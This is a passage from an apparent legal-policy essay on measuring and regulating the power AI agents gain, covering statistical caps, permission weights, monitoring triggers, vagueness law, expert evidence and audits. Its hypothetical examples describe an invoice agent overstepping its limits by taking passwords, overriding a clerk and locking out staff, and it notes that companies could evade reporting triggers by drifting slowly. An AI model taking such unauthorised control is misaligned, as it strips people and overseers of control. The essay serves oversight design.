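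Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution. A regulator that penalised every score above 1.0 would wrongly penalise an agent exactly at the cap half the time. To limit the chance of that mistake to 5%, the regulator can act only on scores above 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.1, or about 1.16. With this margin, many agents that really are over the cap also escape a penalty.

| True score | Chance of a test score above 1.16 |
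|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 64% |
| 1.3 | 91% |

Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the line to 1.08. But extra runs can't correct a simulation that is easier or harder than the real office.

The law would also have to fix the number of tests. If a regulator tested an agent every month and the agent's true score was exactly at the cap, the regulator would have a 46% chance of wrongly penalising it at least once in a year. If the company could instead submit the best of five results, it would have a 58% chance of submitting a score of 1.0 or less for an agent whose true score was 1.1.

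The effective limit also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the company had to show with the same confidence that its agent was under the cap, it would need a score below about 0.84. For any score between 0.84 and 1.16, whichever side had to prove its case would lose. The Beijing red lines would place the burden on developers. With a cap of 1.0 and the same margin for every agent, even the limited account would then fail, so the regulator would have to set a higher cap.

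The same kind of margin would change the result for GPT-4o on the forum site. Song and colleagues' three estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05 bits when only the random seed changed. With a cap of 0.7 bits, a regulator would need an estimate of about 0.79 bits to find a violation, and none of the three was that high.

A margin in bits makes sense only if the measure shows how far apart two agents are, not just which ranks higher. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies a standard classification of scales to this problem. A leaderboard is an *ordinal* scale, because it ranks models without showing the distance between them. Training time is a *ratio* scale, with a true zero, so doubling the figure means twice as much time. Empowerment has a true zero in theory, but the rank correlations for EELMA's estimates show only that they put cases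 in roughly the right order.

### Weights from a formal measure

Money and processor-hours are measured on ratio scales, and auditors can read both directly from records. The difficulty was weighting them against each other and against credentials. A regulator could set the weights with a formal measure by calculating how much power the clerk would lose if an agent used each permission. It would publish the results as a schedule and never run the formula on an individual agent.

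The clerk starts with 2 bits, as in the earlier example. Suppose one in ten payments in the regulator's model office is for $500 or less.

| Permission | Clerk's remaining power | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a typeface | 2 bits | 0 |
| Pay up to $500 without approval | 1.78 bits | 0.22 |
| Remove the approval requirement | 0.81 bits | 1.19 |
| Lock out the finance staff | 0 bits | 2.00 |

Suppose an agent's score is the largest weight among its permissions, and the cap is 1. The limited account scores 0.22 and complies, while the administrator account scores 2 and breaks the rule. Merging accounts no longer helps the company, because the weights belong to permissions. The company could object to the weights when the regulator proposed them. After that, it could dispute which permissions the agent held but not their weights, just as a driver can't argue in court that the alcohol limit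 should be 90 milligrams.

The weights still depend on the regulator's choice of goals. This method would give processor-hours zero weight, because the clerk loses nothing until the agent uses them. The rule would also miss access that nobody granted, as in the Medicare breach.

A schedule of permissions would also miss new kinds of permission. In 1992, Congress imposed royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definition of a digital recording left out computer hard drives. A court found that the law did not cover an early MP3 player that copied music from a computer, and the law was obsolete within six years. A software supplier could invent a "payment routing" permission that appears on no schedule. The regulator could give every unlisted permission the highest weight until it has assessed that permission. This would delay some harmless software, but it would give suppliers a reason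 to ask for an assessment.

### A score that starts an investigation

Suppose a company must report any month in which the satisfaction floor falls by more than half a bit. In the earlier example, the floor fell from 1.97 bits to 0.74 when a new agent began overriding the clerk. An investigator would then ask for the access records and check whether anyone had authorised the change. The case against the company would rest on those records, so the regulator would not have to defend the floor in court.

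This design can tolerate many more errors than a cap can. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 agents, 100 of which have taken control they should not have. If the trigger flags 90% of those and 5% of the others, it produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged agents have done anything wrong. That rate is far too low to prove wrongdoing, but it may be acceptable as a reason to make a simple inquiry, such as asking an IT manager how the agent got a password.

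Lawmakers have so far preferred to use events as triggers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control even without injury. A power score could cover cases that both acts miss, such as an agent that quietly takes over a clerk's decisions without injuring anyone or escaping its developer's control.

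A company could stay under the trigger by moving slowly. Three monthly falls of 0.4 bits would lower the clerk's floor by 1.2 bits without triggering a report, so the rule would also need a fixed starting point. Random inspections would be of limited help. In the example, the trigger misses ten of the 100 agents, and inspecting 300 unflagged agents would have only about a 27% chance of finding any of them.

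### "Undue" power and vagueness

Under an open standard, a court would ask whether the invoice agent's gain in power was undue. The most useful evidence might be whether the IT manager gave permission. A company could still prepare a defence by authorising every agent in writing to use every account, but the court could ask whether that authorisation was reasonable.

The FRONTIER Act contains a standard of this type. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to assess whether the developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give a unit for either.

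US courts can strike down a criminal statute as unconstitutionally vague, and this limit applies to a standard with criminal penalties. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, a Texas Law Review article, gives the Supreme Court's two reasons. People must have fair notice of what the law forbids, and legislators must not leave it to police, prosecutors, judges and juries to decide what counts as a crime. Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether the vagueness doctrine is legitimate.

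The word "undue" has already survived such a challenge. Courts read the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, as a ban on undue restraints of trade. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the defendants argued that nobody should go to prison for misjudging a matter of degree. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law is "full of instances" in which a person's fate depends on such a judgment.

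A year later, in a case about Kentucky's competition laws, the U.S. Supreme Court found a limit. Kentucky had made sellers guess what the fair market value of their goods would be "under other than existing conditions", and the Court held this unconstitutional because sellers could not know the standard in advance. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk. But it said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct".

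A ban on undue increases in POWER would look more like the Kentucky law than the Sherman Act, because a company would have to guess how well its agent would do with goals the agent doesn't have. A ban on taking passwords without permission would instead apply to what the agent actually did. The American superintelligence bill is more open to a fair-notice challenge, since it attaches criminal penalties to what a system could do. Publishing a formula and its inputs would reduce the fair-notice problem.

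Permission can be vague too. The main US computer-crime law forbids access "without authorization". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that, read literally, the law would make it a crime to share a password with a spouse in breach of a website's terms. Courts eventually interpreted the wording more narrowly, but only after prosecutors had charged people for breaking workplace rules. A law on AI agents would therefore need to define who can authorise what. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties, such as the FRONTIER Act, than in criminal laws.

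### Measures of power as expert evidence

Experts who testify about a measure of power in a US federal court would face a second limit. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, what its error rate is and what standards control its use. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, which include sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* explains that the change was meant to correct widespread mistakes by courts. Courts may have made these mistakes partly because *Daubert* mentioned this standard of proof only in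 a footnote.

In a trial about the invoice agent, opposing experts could choose different reward distributions, so that one reports a POWER of 4/5 and the other 2/3 for the same administrator account. Both calculations would be correct, but neither expert could support the choice of rewards with facts. A judge could reasonably exclude both, much as the Supreme Court in *Morris* declined to rely on an index that ignored how people vote.

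EELMA would have a different weakness, because its developers measured its error on two puzzles and nobody knows its error on a company's accounting software. The satisfaction floor would do better if the clerk had recorded each goal at the time.

Prescribing the measure in a statute would avoid most of this argument. An expert would no longer have to defend the formula, only show that the auditor had tested the right agent and followed the procedure.

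### What auditors can see

Several governments are setting up AI audits that could support such rules. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. This protects trade secrets but would make it hard for a second auditor to recompute a score from the same records. The FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems and require licensed assessors to report any significant limits on what they could see.

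The Illinois law applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. The business that uses the invoice agent is unlikely to be one of them, yet its access system holds the record of the password. Auditors would also check developers mainly against safety frameworks the developers wrote themselves, so they could find full compliance without anyone having measured power.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lowest takes weeks or a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors gather direct evidence over months and check that the tested model is the one in use, but they still could not detect sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year; the third is very difficult at present and the fourth is infeasible.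 If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would shift part of the burden of proof to the company.

Access doesn't help much without a method. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to OpenAI's federal blueprint because its main requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

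The White House's latest timetable doesn't solve this problem. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their own minimum standards for technical safety controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

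### Rules and standards

Schauer defends precise rules by arguing that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60. The technology trade group TechNet made a similar argument against the Illinois audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, complained of "highly subjective determinations" by private auditors, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

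The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because the Act doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, so methods can change with the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally against responding to new technologies with prescriptive legislation. Courts have applied the Sherman Act's broad standard since 1890, which shows that such a standard can last.

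The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing when similar cases arise often. His argument favours a precise rule for invoice agents, because thousands of companies might use similar ones, and a standard for the few developers whose models might be able to overthrow a government.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law should also create institutions that can produce rules. Hadfield's examples include a register of autonomous agents and *regulatory markets*, in which private organisations regulate companies under government oversight. The FRONTIER Act resembles this idea in that each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own metrics. Two organisations could then assess the same agent with different measures of power, and a developer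 would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

A legislature could also combine a standard with a number, as American competition law does. The statute would forbid undue gains in power, and the regulator would publish the schedule of weights as guidance. It would be hard to decide whether a score under the cap should protect the company. Full protection would let the company plan with confidence but also exploit every gap in the schedule, while no protection would leave it guessing what "undue" means. As a compromise, the law could presume that a company under the cap had complied, and let the regulator rebut this with evidence such as a log showing that the agent had removed the clerk's approval.
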